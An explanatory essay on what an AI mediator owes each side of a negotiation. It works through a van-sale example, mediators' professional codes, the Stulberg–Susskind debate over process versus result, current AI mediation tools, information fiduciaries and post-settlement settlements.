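# What a trustworthy AI mediator owes each side of a negotiation

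## How mediation works and where language models come in

In mediation, a third party with no power to decide the outcome helps the sides of a dispute or negotiation reach their own agreement. People use it for divorces, unpaid bills, quarrels at work and claims between companies. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, defines a mediator partly as someone "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties".

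In an ordinary negotiation, the parties talk without a third person. In court a judge decides, and in arbitration a private judge does, because the parties have agreed in advance to obey the ruling. The American Arbitration Association, which provides both arbitration and mediation, already uses AI in arbitration. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the software drafts an award, then a human arbitrator checks it and issues a final, binding order. A mediator cannot issue a binding order. Under the Hawaii State Judiciary's *Dispute Resolution Procedures*, for example, a case that does not settle in mediation stays on track for trial. Many countries require people to try mediation before they sue, but even there nobody has to sign a settlement.

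### A van for sale

Ana is selling a van and will take no less than 6,000 for it, perhaps because a dealer would give her that much tomorrow. Ben wants the van and will pay up to 9,000. Neither knows the other's limit, which is the worst price a party would accept before walking away (economists call it a reservation price). Because Ben's limit is higher than Ana's, any price between the two leaves both of them better off than no sale. Negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement.

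A sale would create a surplus of 3,000. The surplus is the total value an agreement creates for the parties compared with no agreement, and the price determines only how they divide it. At a price *p*, Ana gains *p* − 6,000 and Ben gains 9,000 − *p*, so their gains always total 3,000. At 7,500 they gain 1,500 each; at 8,500 Ana gains 2,500 and Ben gains 500. A mediator who nudges the price up by 100 therefore moves 100 from Ben to Ana.

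Most deals cover more than price. Suppose Ben has a job starting on Friday and having the van by then is worth 400 to him, while an early handover would cost Ana 100 because she would have to hire a car. They have settled on 7,500 with a handover the week after. If they switch to 7,700 with a handover on Friday, Ana receives 200 more and spends 100 on the car, and Ben pays 200 more for something worth 400 to him. The surplus rises by 300 to 3,300. This increase is a joint gain, meaning extra value that comes from trading terms the parties value differently. The switch is also a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Once they have a deal, changing only the price can't be a Pareto improvement, because one party's gain is the other's loss.

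Mediators teach the same idea with an example of two people who want the same orange. One wants the pulp and the other wants the rind, so asking them why they want it leads to a better division than cutting it in half.

Missing information stands in the way. Ana does not know about Friday, and Ben has a good reason not to tell her, since a seller who knows how badly he needs the van will ask for more. Each also has reason to hide their limit from the other. If Ana overestimates Ben's limit and insists on 9,500, the sale falls through even though a deal was possible. A mediator is useful in large part because each of them might tell the mediator what they would not tell the other.

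### From the first call to a signed agreement

For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators (16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates) about how a case runs. Before the parties meet, the mediator interviews them, works out whether the case suits mediation, and explains what will happen. All 21 mediators said a case's suitability depends mainly on the parties' willingness to take part.

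Then the parties describe their grievances. In small-claims and workplace cases, they usually do this in a joint session, where the mediator meets with all parties together. Mediators in family, divorce and business cases more often keep the sides apart, and some carry messages between rooms.

When discussion turns to terms, many mediators use the caucus, a private meeting with one party; 13 of the 21 mentioned it. People can admit things there without losing face, and the mediator can ask blunt questions, such as "Could you actually pay this?" The mediator often promises to keep what a party says in caucus confidential, according to *The Mediation Process and Dispute Resolution*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. Ana might say 6,000 in her caucus, and Ben might say 9,000 in his. The mediator would then know how far each would go and that a deal is possible, while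 Ana and Ben would each know only their own limit.

If the parties agree, someone writes down the terms. Mediators in business and small-claims cases often draft a document for a court to make binding. Until that happens, or until both parties sign, the deal can easily fail. One divorce case reopened a year later because a spouse would not sign, having not yet had a lawyer review the terms.

### Guiding the talk or proposing the terms

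A facilitative mediator only guides the discussion, while an evaluative mediator gives opinions about the case and proposes terms. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) did much to popularize the two terms. It offered a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help people choose one. With Ana and Ben, a facilitative mediator would ask Ben what he needs the van for and let the pair work out the rest. An evaluative mediator might tell them that vans of this age sell for about 7,500 and suggest that they agree on that price.

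People have disputed for decades whether the second of these is mediation at all. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), a reply to Riskin, granted that many mediators assess the fair or likely court outcome when talks need a push, and that mixed processes can be useful, but argued that evaluation by a neutral should be called something else. Practice seems to depend more on the type of case than on the theory. Among the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, those in business and small-claims work were more directive, while those in divorce and workplace disputes stayed facilitative. The two styles are also harder to separate than their labels suggest, since a mediator who asks a party whether he could really pay is politely giving an opinion.

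### What a language model does, and what it gets to see

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, serve in mediation as assistants to a human mediator, drafters of proposals, or sole mediators. These roles differ in how much of the judgment is left to the model and in what information it receives. Both differences matter equally for the later questions of secrecy and favouritism.

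Most tools in use are assistants, which work from the case documents, the mediator's notes or a transcript of the talks, according to the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* (2026) describes a dispute over three highway contracts in which the parties had produced more than 60,000 pages and argued for over a year. The mediator used AI to find the most expensive disputed items and the places where the two sides were closer than they sounded, then used those findings to write no more than ten questions for each side. Each side could amend the questions before the other saw them. The $34 million claim settled for $20 million after two days of mediation. The association sells mediation, and a single case without a comparison cannot show how much the software contributed. The case does illustrate the assistant's role, since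 the AI sorted the record and the mediator decided what to do with the result.

An assistant can also talk to the parties. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) uses a quarrel between roommates to test a system that interviews each negotiator privately and prepares them before they meet. Such a system has information that a transcript of the joint session would not contain.

When a language model drafts proposals, it supplies terms and a human decides whether and how to use them. The Program on Negotiation describes a dispute over a broken lease in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side would not go above $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, got $275,000, and kept it to himself. He then asked both sides to agree to accept the hidden number if they could not settle. They agreed, but went back to bargaining, apparently because neither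 wanted a chatbot to decide. They settled at $270,000. By contrast, Lina, a mediator and one of the 21 interviewees, told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a case in which an AI's suggested settlement figure "became a bit of a problem" because the talks fixated on it and stalled. Two anecdotes prove little, but they suggest that a number from a machine affects a negotiation whether or not it is right.

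When a language model is the sole mediator, it deals with the parties directly. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, built such a mediator for an experiment on a dispute over a basketball jersey that the buyer says is the wrong one. The buyer and seller argue by chat over a refund, the bad reviews they have posted about each other, and apologies. After each message, a small model reads the conversation and rates the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating is above seven, a larger model writes a message to the parties. The mediator is instructed to be "neutral", to steer towards a "voluntary agreement", and to consider intervening when, for example, the talk turns hostile or one side makes unreasonable demands. Deciding whether a demand is unreasonable requires evaluation, although the rest of the prompt reads as facilitative.

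The model also sees what each side wants. Both spread 100 points over the issues. The buyer, which was itself a language model in every run, put 57 on the refund and 14 on keeping its review up. The human sellers on average put about 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting that review taken down. There is a joint gain in those numbers. Compare three settlements on these two issues alone, counting a partial refund as half a refund:

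| Settlement | Buyer's points | Average seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, review stays | 14 | 39 | 53 |
| Partial refund, review removed | 28.5 | 49.5 | 78 |
| Full refund, review removed | 57 | 30 | 87 |

Moving from the top row to the middle one is a Pareto improvement. The bottom row has the highest total, but the seller does worse there than with no refund. A mediator told to raise the total would therefore recommend a different deal from one told to leave nobody worse off.

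The operator (the company, court or person that deploys an AI mediator) has to choose between such instructions. In *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution), Sullivan, Shack and Henry ask whether a given model will aim mainly at settlement, how much weight it will put on the relationship between the parties, and how much emotion it will let them show. They worry that a model trained to one set of values may not vary its approach from case to case, as a skilled human mediator may.

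The experiment also made the mediator's job easier by supplying the preferences in advance. Outside a laboratory, a mediator usually has to ask for them, and Ana has a strong incentive to slant her answer.

### An AI mediator on the market

Adri, a service from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, uses a model as the mediator. *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, the company's January 2026 statement, describes an "AI Mediator" that questions each party, makes the first settlement proposal and carries the case through to a written agreement and payment. The parties don't have to be online at the same time. According to LawNext (2026), a legal-technology news site that covered the launch under the same headline, each party has a private intake chat and corrects a summary of it, and then the two exchange summaries. Adri proposes terms, and each party votes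 to accept or reject them and can explain why. The process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days, at a base price of $299. The founder, Renee Jackson, thinks it is best for two-party disputes under $25,000.

Each side can see the other's votes but not the explanations, so Ana would learn that Ben had turned down 8,500 but not that he had told Adri he might manage 8,200. But the company now sells mainly to mediation providers, who can follow a case on a dashboard and step in. Jackson told Mediation Magazine, for its profile *Meet Adri*, that they "can see literally everything", including private feedback. The first version had no human involved, but testers said they would feel more comfortable with one somewhere in the process.

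Adri is hard to place on Riskin's grid. It works only from the case file, offers no legal analysis and does not predict how a court would rule, all of which seems facilitative. Yet it opens by proposing terms, which many human evaluative mediators would do only late in the mediation. How well this works is still unclear, because the pilot programmes had only begun to produce case data when the magazine spoke to Jackson.

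Some people will encounter Adri without looking for it, because the company 9to5 Docs has made Dyspute.ai the default mediation provider in its legal agreements for startups, with arbitration to follow if the parties do not settle. Courts may become operators too. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County announced plans to design and test an online system for resolving cases with Stanford Law School and the firm ODR.com. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes the platform, which is not yet in use, as AI-enabled. The project grew out of work on evictions. In 2023 nearly 92 percent of the county's landlords in eviction cases had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants, so an AI mediator there could face parties far less evenly matched than Ana and Ben.

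### Four views of what a mediator owes

Human mediators disagree about their duties. Sophie, a divorce mediator in the interviews by Garcia Ayala and colleagues, thinks that pushing the parties towards an agreement "is overstepping". Another mediator, Stephen, had a case in which "the husband wanted the wife on the street", and he worked on the husband until the couple reached an agreement he considered fair.

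Sophie's instinct fits the view that a mediator owes the parties an even-handed process and must leave the result to them. Stephen's fits the view that a mediator also owes them a fair result, or at least must not help bring about an unfair one. A third view, rooted in bargaining theory, is that a mediator owes both sides a better agreement than they would have found on their own. Some people hold that only humans can owe such duties, so a language model may help a mediator but cannot be one.

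## Two readings of the professional codes: an even-handed process or a fair result

Sophie would leave the terms to the couple and Stephen would not, but both could defend their positions using the same professional code. Mediators' codes entitle the parties to an impartial process and to free, informed decisions. Most are much vaguer about whether a mediator may help write an unfair deal, so they can be read in two ways. On the process reading, which supports Sophie, the mediator is not responsible for the terms. On the result reading, which supports Stephen, the mediator is also responsible for a deal that is grossly unfair to the weaker side or to people outside the talks.

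### What the Model Standards require

The main American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution issued in 2005 as a revision of a 1994 text. The standards use "shall" for rules that bind the mediator and "should" for practices that a mediator may drop only for very strong reasons. They have no legal force until a court or regulator adopts them.

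Self-determination comes first. It is the parties' right to make free, informed and uncoerced decisions about the process and the result. The drafters conceded that a mediator cannot guarantee an informed choice, but where appropriate, the mediator should make the parties aware of how important it is to consult other professionals. A mediator must not undermine a party's choice for a higher settlement rate or a bigger fee, or under pressure from a court or mediation provider. An operator who tuned a model to settle as many cases as possible would have trouble complying with that rule.

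Impartiality means "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator must turn down a case they cannot handle impartially, avoid even the appearance of taking sides, and withdraw if they can no longer be impartial.

The rules on conflicts of interest require the mediator to look for any ties to the parties or the dispute and disclose them. The mediator may then continue if everyone agrees. But if a reasonable observer might think the conflict undermines the integrity of the mediation, the mediator must withdraw, even if both parties want them to stay. A related rule discourages fees that depend on the result or the size of the settlement.

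The standard for competence is looser, since anyone may mediate if the parties are satisfied that they are competent. A mediator who discovers midway that they can't handle the case competently must discuss this with the parties and then get help, withdraw or take some other suitable step.

The mediator must keep everything they learn confidential, unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. What a party reveals in caucus has extra protection, since the mediator may not convey it to anyone else "directly or indirectly" without that party's consent.

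The standard on the quality of the process requires the mediator to promote procedural fairness and the parties' competence to take part, and forbids knowingly misrepresenting a material fact. If a party has difficulty understanding the options, the mediator should explore ways to help. If someone is using the mediation to further a crime, the mediator learns of domestic violence, or anyone's conduct makes it impossible to follow the standards, then depending on the case the mediator must or should take appropriate steps, up to ending the mediation.

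That list does not include unfair terms. If one party freely and knowingly signs away most of what she owns, the mediator has no express ground for stopping.

The duties also conflict. Explaining something to one party helps that party make an informed choice but may look like favouritism to the other. Ana may need a fact that Ben revealed in caucus. The drafters did not rank the standards, so the mediator has to work out how to resolve these conflicts. In *Mediation Standards of Conduct*, a May 2026 column for the American Arbitration Association, Susan Nauss Exon and Tom Watts use the first conflict as their example of how ethics and morals can differ. A mediator who no longer appears impartial after protecting a less powerful party may breach a professional code without doing anything immoral.

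A party harmed by a breach may also have no remedy. Exon and Watts point out that under California's rules for court-connected civil mediation, a violation is not grounds for suing the mediator or challenging the settlement. Florida has a disciplinary process, but they suggest that many other codes may be guidance "without any teeth".

### Codes that go further on fairness

The voluntary *European Code of Conduct for Mediators* (2004) closely fits the process reading, because it defines impartiality as a commitment "to serve all parties equally with respect to the process of mediation". But mediators must also take possible imbalances of power into account, and must take all appropriate measures to ensure that the parties give "knowing and informed consent", which is a heavier burden than recommending a professional. If a settlement looks illegal or unenforceable, the mediator must inform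 the parties and may end the mediation, though neither rule covers a lawful settlement that heavily favors one side.

Some codes do call on the mediator to judge the terms of an agreement. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules for Alternative Dispute Resolution* (1997) require a neutral to withdraw whenever a proposed resolution is "unconscionable", which in law means so one-sided that a court may refuse to enforce it. IBA-DRF, a Pakistani body that certifies mediators, has the same rule and defines an unconscionable agreement as one in which a party has exploited an imbalance of power so far that the agreement "shocks the conscience" and violates accepted norms of fairness. Under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), a mediator should suspend or end the process in several circumstances, including when an agreement is unconscionable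 or unsafe, or when one party withholds information that the other needs to decide.

The International Mediation Institute (IMI), a foundation in The Hague, sets standards for mediators worldwide. Its current *Code of Professional Conduct* includes both neutrality and fairness among its principles, according to the institute's summary for people who want to complain about a mediator. The proposed replacement, the *Revised IMI Code of Conduct for Mediators* (2024), was still out for public consultation in June 2026. It covers the weaker party in more detail than any of the other codes.

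Under the draft, a mediator can remain impartial while giving one party extra help to protect that party's self-determination. The help must meet four conditions: it is the minimum necessary, the mediator does what they can to avoid looking partial, it does not compromise the mediator's other duties, and it does not undermine public trust in the process. If the parties are about to agree on terms that look "grossly unfair", the mediator must take appropriate steps, ending the mediation only as a last resort. The draft gives outsiders less protection, requiring the mediator to make sure at the start that the parties know the importance of considering children and anyone else the outcome is likely to affect substantially.

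### AI in the codes

Neither the American Model Standards nor the *European Code of Conduct for Mediators* has any provision on AI. A joint committee of the sponsoring bodies is now assessing the Model Standards. The International Mediation Institute's draft defines online mediation as mediation by "a human mediator" using information technology, which excludes a service such as Adri. In Britain, the Civil Mediation Council's *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators* (2026), also a draft, permits "digital tools" if they have a clear purpose and safeguards and the participants consent, but it does not name AI.

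The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts has gone furthest in addressing AI. It counts AI and large language models as technology that a mediator must use competently, and says they should support the process without defining it. Other bodies have put their advice in separate documents, such as the Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* and the American Arbitration Association's *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR*. This guidance is for people who use AI in their work. When a model mediates alone, its operator has to adapt duties written for a person, which requires choosing a reading of them.

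### Stulberg's case for stopping at the process

The classic defence of the process reading is Stulberg's (1981) *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*. Earlier in the debate, Lawrence Susskind, a planning professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed in 1981 that mediators of environmental disputes, such as those over dams and power stations, should take responsibility for the outcome. Stulberg replied that a person who did so might be useful but would not be a mediator.

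Much of Stulberg's argument concerns what people will tell someone who wants a particular result. In one of Susskind's cases, a fight over the Foothills water project near Denver, the go-between was a congressman who had already publicly backed one party's position. Susskind thought the congressman's political clout had helped. Stulberg asked what the parties would have kept from the congressman. A group might hide its internal divisions, or a compromise it could accept, for fear of weakening its legal or political position. The parties might also wonder whether the agenda, or even the meeting times, suited the congressman's preferred outcome. Likewise, if Ben knows that the mediator is looking out for Ana, he would be foolish to admit that he can pay 9,000.

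Stulberg also asked who had authorized the mediator to hold out for the best outcome. The parties accepted help in reaching an agreement. A mediator who blocks a deal both parties want has started to decide the case for them, and in Stulberg's view that brings mediation closer to arbitration. Stulberg (2012) later compared the non-neutral mediator to "a bully or a philosopher king", and added that if mediators were like that, citizens should criticize the courts and agencies that promote or require mediation. This concern is more serious now that courts are considering AI systems, because a single set of instructions could apply one view of fairness to every case on a court's list.

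Stulberg thought that a mediator cannot speak for outsiders, because the mediator doesn't know who they are, what they would have said or what matters most to them. He argued that if mediation fails to protect the public interest in some kind of dispute, people should use a different procedure.

Stulberg's mediator still plays an active role, explaining the law, finding data the parties lack and telling people bluntly when a demand is hopeless. If an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it is legal and whether they would accept its principle as a general rule. The mediator can raise these objections without becoming an advocate for a particular outcome.

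### Susskind's case for answering for the result

Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, began by asking how the people mediators affect could "chastise, sue, or fire them". Labour mediators belonged to organisations with codes, could be sued for breaking the rules, and found it harder to get work after the parties dismissed them. Many environmental mediators took a single case and answered to no professional body.

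He also thought that the usual test of success, whether the parties like their agreement and it holds, was too narrow. It works tolerably for an employer and a union, where the law settles who the parties are and both will negotiate again in a few years. In an environmental dispute, it may be unclear who should take part. Those who do can reach an agreement that pleases them all but endangers public health or leaves later generations with what Susskind called "environmental time bombs". Even an informal settlement can become a precedent for people who had no part in it. He therefore wanted mediators to concern themselves with unrepresented groups, long-term effects and precedents, and with joint gains that the parties had missed.

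John Haynes argued that divorce mediators should strengthen the weaker spouse, which extends the same responsibility to the people in the room. The reasoning is that a process can treat two people identically and still favour the one who arrived with more money, better information or less fear.

This is a serious problem for Stulberg, and his own advice makes it worse. He wrote that a mediator pressing the parties to move should go by a sense of what is attainable. But what is attainable depends partly on how easily each party can walk away. A mediator who follows his advice will often press the weaker party harder, because its concessions are easier to get. His suggestion that people use another procedure is also less help to a tenant without a lawyer, whose alternative is an eviction hearing.

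Stulberg has good answers on other points. The Foothills example shows how quickly concern for the result can become power over the parties. Susskind's call to maximize joint gains would require a mediator to compare every possible plan for a river valley. Stulberg also considered whether announcing such a role at the outset would be enough. He granted that some parties might want it, but thought they would then be consulting an expert.

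The two readings are closest on information. Self-determination matters in both and includes making an informed choice, and a mediator can supply a missing fact without having an opinion about the price. The readings differ most on people outside the negotiation, because even Ana and Ben's informed consent cannot replace theirs.

### Ana, Ben's lawyer and the price of a van

Suppose Ben has brought a lawyer and Ana has come alone. Vans like hers sell for 8,500, but she doesn't know this and is about to accept 6,500 because her only other offer was the dealer's 6,000.

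By her own reckoning, Ana gains 500. But if advertising the van would cost her 300 in time and fees, she could clear 8,200 by selling it to someone else, so the deal leaves her 1,700 worse off than that sale would. Ben, who would pay up to 9,000 to avoid searching for another van, gains 2,500. The information would raise Ana's limit from 6,000 to 8,200 and shrink the surplus they have to divide from 3,000 to 800. She would still have reason to sell to Ben, but at a price between 8,200 and 9,000.

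Under the Model Standards, the mediator may tell her the figure if they are qualified by training or experience to give that information and doing so is consistent with their other duties. Ben's lawyer will object that this help costs his client about 2,000. The mediator can best answer that objection by announcing a rule before knowing whom it will favour, such as showing both parties recent sale prices in every case. But if the mediator knows the figure only because Ben disclosed it in caucus, confidentiality rules out passing it on. The mediator may be able to find the same prices in public listings and share those instead, although looking them up because of what Ben said comes close to using his secret.

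The Model Standards don't require the mediator to tell Ana what the van is worth. The *European Code of Conduct for Mediators* comes closer, but "informed consent" could mean that she understands the contract or that she also knows the van's value. The International Mediation Institute's draft covers almost exactly her situation. It requires a mediator to end the mediation if a party unknowingly lacks a relevant fact, a reasonable person who knew the fact would refuse the deal, and the mediator has tried every permitted way of making the party aware of it. Those ways include asking questions and encouraging the party to consult an expert. With a party's consent, the mediator may also provide information within the mediator's competence, but may not give financial advice. Telling Ana that similar vans sell for about 8,500 would probably count as information, while telling her not to take 6,500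 would be advice.

The safe minimum is to suggest that Ana seek advice. Under the Hawaii State Judiciary's *VIII. Parties’ Ability to Negotiate*, mediators should encourage participants to disclose information fully to each other and to get outside advice. But a general suggestion to see a lawyer may be nearly useless to Ana, because a lawyer could cost a good part of what she stands to lose and she doesn't know anything is wrong. "Have you checked what similar vans sell for?" is a better question, and checking is free. She may also assume that a mediator would warn her about a bad price. Lawyers who mediate have to correct that kind of misunderstanding. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, they must make sure that people without lawyers understand the mediator's role.

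### Two sets of instructions

An operator who accepts the process reading might instruct a model as follows:

> Give both parties the same chance to speak and the same factual information. Before either accepts, ask both whether they want time to check prices or take advice. Do not judge whether the terms are fair. Stop if a party is under coercion or cannot follow what is happening, or if you cannot remain impartial.

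On the result reading, the instructions would go further:

Before drafting terms, the AI mediator should estimate what each party could get elsewhere. If a party is about to accept much less and seems not to know it, the mediator should give both parties the relevant public facts. It should also ask who else the deal will affect. If the terms are still grossly unfair, it should end the mediation without drafting them.

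Both sets would also contain the rule on caucus secrets. In many cases they would produce the same conversation, but not in all:

| Situation | Process instructions | Result instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks what such vans sell for | Show both parties the listings | Show both parties the listings |
| Ana does not ask and is about to accept 6,500 | Ask both whether they want to check prices | Tell both that similar vans sell for about 8,500 |
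| Ana knows the price and still wants to accept | Write up the deal | Write it up unless it is grossly unfair |
| Ana's brother, who works with the van, is absent | Ask whether he could block the sale | Also ask what losing the van would do to him |

The second row matters most, because Ana is unlikely to ask about something she doesn't know she is missing. A human mediator with Stulberg's views might notice her hesitate and ask again, while a model given the process instructions might ask once, accept "no, I'm fine" and move on.

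The result instructions have a different weakness, which is that someone has to decide what "grossly unfair" means. If the operator sets the line at 25 percent below the market price, a sale at 6,500 passes and one at 6,300 does not. If the operator lets the model set the line, neither party can predict where it will fall. The estimate of 8,500 may also be wrong, perhaps because Ana's van has a worn gearbox. A human mediator can make that mistake too, but a model that systematically overvalues old vans will repeat it in every such case. Searching listings is far easier for a model than comparing plans for a river valley was for a mediator in 1981, so part of Stulberg's practical objection has weakened, but his question about authority still stands.

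If the model ends the mediation without telling Ana why, she and Ben can still agree on 6,500 by themselves the same afternoon, so withdrawal protects her less than it seems to. It keeps the mediator from taking part in a bad deal, but the missing fact might have prevented the deal. An operator who wants to protect weaker parties would therefore do better to focus on informing them early and keep withdrawal for coercion, illegality and shocking terms.

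The profession has not settled this choice, so it falls to the operator. *Neutrality in 2020*, a reply to Stulberg's article, calls the article "foundational" but questions whether mediators now understand neutrality as he intended. The International Mediation Institute's *Event Invitation* (2026) advertised a discussion of how mediators can become "active guardians of fairness". Susskind's question about accountability now applies to the operator, since Ana cannot chastise or sue a model. The closest existing rules for an operator are in the *European Code of Conduct for Mediation Providers* (2018) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. Under that voluntary code, an organisation that provides mediation should monitor its service, run a fair complaints procedure and disclose any income from a party that could affect its impartiality. For example, a company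 that earned most of its fees from landlords should tell the tenant.

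## The view that a mediator owes both sides a better agreement

Susskind also wanted mediators to look for joint gains that the parties had missed, and that part of the case doesn't depend on a theory of fairness. Suppose a mediator has talked to Ana and Ben in private and can see a deal that both would prefer to the one they are about to sign. Keeping quiet would leave both worse off than they need to be. On the third view of a mediator's duties, the mediator owes it to them to look for such deals and propose them.

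Bargaining theory explains why agreements that are better for both sides are likely to exist. If both sides knew exactly what every term was worth to each of them, they could find the best agreement mostly by calculation. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor who wrote much of the early theory of negotiation, called this ideal "full, open, truthful exchange", and real negotiators fall well short of it.

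### Why negotiators miss joint gains

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, trace the shortfall to two causes. One is fear of exploitation, since both sides share the gains from a disclosure but only the person who discloses risks the other side taking advantage of it.

Suppose Ana needs money this week. Fast payment is worth 500 to her and would cost Ben 100, because he would have to borrow for a few weeks. If she says so while they are still negotiating the price, they can share a gain of 400, or 200 each if they split it evenly. But Ben may also realize that she can't wait for another buyer, and lower his offer. If that loses her more than the 200 she would gain, she would have done better to say nothing. Ben is in the same position if he badly wants a warranty. Both keep quiet, and the contract includes neither fast payment nor a warranty.

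The other cause is that the search is hard even for people with nothing to hide. Negotiators tend to assume that whatever the other side wants must come at their own expense, and they often keep assuming it after the talks have given them reason not to. Yang and Nyarko cite a 1996 review by Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec of 32 studies, in which about one agreement in five missed an outcome that both parties wanted. When the parties want different things, they have to compare packages of terms, and ten yes-or-no terms make 1,024 possible packages even without varying the price. Some people also don't know their own interests very well. Ben may not think about a warranty until someone asks him what would happen if the van broke down in March.

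A mediator who hears both sides in confidence can help with both problems, but only if Ana and Ben have reason to trust the mediator with what they know.

### The information fiduciary

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally for another person. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) is the best-known attempt to extend the idea to companies that hold personal data. Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty similar to those that doctors, lawyers and accountants owe the people who confide in them. Yang and Nyarko adapt the concept to negotiation. Their information fiduciary is a third party that receives private information from each side and must not use or reveal it in ways that harm the side that disclosed it.

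This duty goes further than the ordinary promise not to repeat what a party says in caucus. A mediator who never mentions Ana's need for cash, but presses her harder than Ben to give way on price because of it, has kept that promise and still used the secret against her. The duty does allow the mediator to use the secret on her behalf, for example by drafting a term under which Ben pays this week.

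Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that a company like Facebook could be loyal to its users in this sense, because its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. A site that was less addictive or collected less data would probably earn less. *Symposium*, their short summary of the argument, adds that informed consent is weak here, since surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests.

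*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) reviews several ways Khan and Pozen considered to resolve the conflict between users' interests and profits. They thought that putting users first would conflict with the law of Delaware, where most of these companies are incorporated. They also did not expect treating users well to pay for itself, because the companies had persistently declined to try it. Legislators could change corporate law, but supporters of the proposal had not asked for that. That left a duty to users that gave way whenever it seriously threatened profits, and Khan and Pozen could not see what such a duty would achieve.

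Tuch replies that directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, while under Balkin's proposal the company itself would owe duties to its users, so nobody would owe loyalty to both groups. Delaware law also requires directors to pursue profit within the law. Once the company had a legal duty to its users, the directors would have to see that it complied, even if a breach would be more profitable. Tuch compares such a company to Goldman Sachs, which has public shareholders and also manages more than a trillion dollars for clients to whom it owes fiduciary duties. When the failed company eToys sued Goldman for breaching a fiduciary duty, the bank did not argue that its directors' duties to shareholders conflicted with such a duty.

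Tuch seems to have the stronger legal argument, but it depends on the duty being law. The two sides are closer on this than they sound. In a 2020 interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pozen predicted that platforms would go on favouring shareholders unless a reform gave directors "no legal choice". Tuch answers that a binding duty to users would do that. For an AI mediator, much therefore depends on what binds the operator. Instructions telling the model to be loyal to both parties are not enough, because the operator can delete them at any time.

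Yang and Nyarko think Khan and Pozen's objection has less force when a mediator serves two individuals in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. Their point is reasonable for a service that charges both sides a flat fee. But an operator can have divided loyalties even if it doesn't sell data, because a landlord with 200 cases a year can switch providers if unhappy with the results, while a tenant with one case has no such influence.

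### Loyalty to Ana and to Ben

Even an operator with no stake in the outcome would have to serve two sides with competing interests, and Tuch's reply does not solve that problem. Tuch accepts that a real conflict can arise when one fiduciary serves two such clients, as large banks often do. Fiduciary law usually deals with these conflicts by narrowing the duty or allowing the clients to give informed consent. Lawyers' clients, for instance, can consent to most of their lawyers' conflicts.

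Ana's own agent would try to sell the van for close to 9,000, and Ben's would try to buy it for little more than 6,000. Nobody can do both jobs, so a mediator's loyalty to each of them has to be more limited than an agent's. It can include a promise not to use what either person reveals against that person, and a duty to look for Pareto improvements, which help at least one of them and hurt neither. The mediator would not take sides on price.

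This is a coherent kind of loyalty, but it needs a baseline, because "hurt" means worse off than under some alternative. Nobody knows what Ana would have got by bargaining alone, so she could never show that the mediator had cost her money. If the parties have already made an agreement, they can use it as the baseline for judging a proposal.

### Improving a deal the parties already have

Raiffa proposed starting from such an agreement in 1985. A post-settlement settlement is a revised deal that someone proposes after a first agreement, and it replaces that agreement only if both parties accept. As Yang and Nyarko describe it, the procedure has four steps:

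1. The parties negotiate in the usual way and reach an agreement.
2. A neutral third party talks to each of them separately, helps them work out what they care about, and invites them to share what they held back.
3. The third party drafts a new agreement.
4. Each party accepts or rejects the draft. If either rejects it, the first agreement stands.

Say Ana and Ben have agreed on 7,500, which gives each a gain of 1,500. Ana now tells the mediator that fast payment is worth 500 to her, and Ben says it would cost him 100. Ben would like a warranty, which is worth 600 to him, and Ana expects it would cost her 200.

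| Change to the deal at 7,500 | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast payment only | +500 | −100 | +400 |
| Warranty only | −200 | +600 | +400 |
| Both | +300 | +500 | +800 |

At a fixed price, Ben would refuse the first change and Ana would refuse the second. Both would accept the package, which raises Ana's gain to 1,800, Ben's to 2,000 and the surplus from 3,000 to 3,800. People who negotiate one term at a time can easily reject both halves of a good trade. The mediator found this trade without learning the lowest price Ana would accept or the highest Ben would pay, because it only needed to know how much each change was worth to each of them.

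Ana and Ben have more reason to be frank now than before. While the price was open, Ben could use Ana's need for cash against her. Now he can't use it to take back any of the 1,500 she has secured, because she can keep the first deal. Yang and Nyarko give the example of someone buying a web domain for a product launch. She hides her deadline while the seller could still hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on a price, she can mention it, and the seller, who had been careful not to look eager, can admit that he would like to close quickly too.

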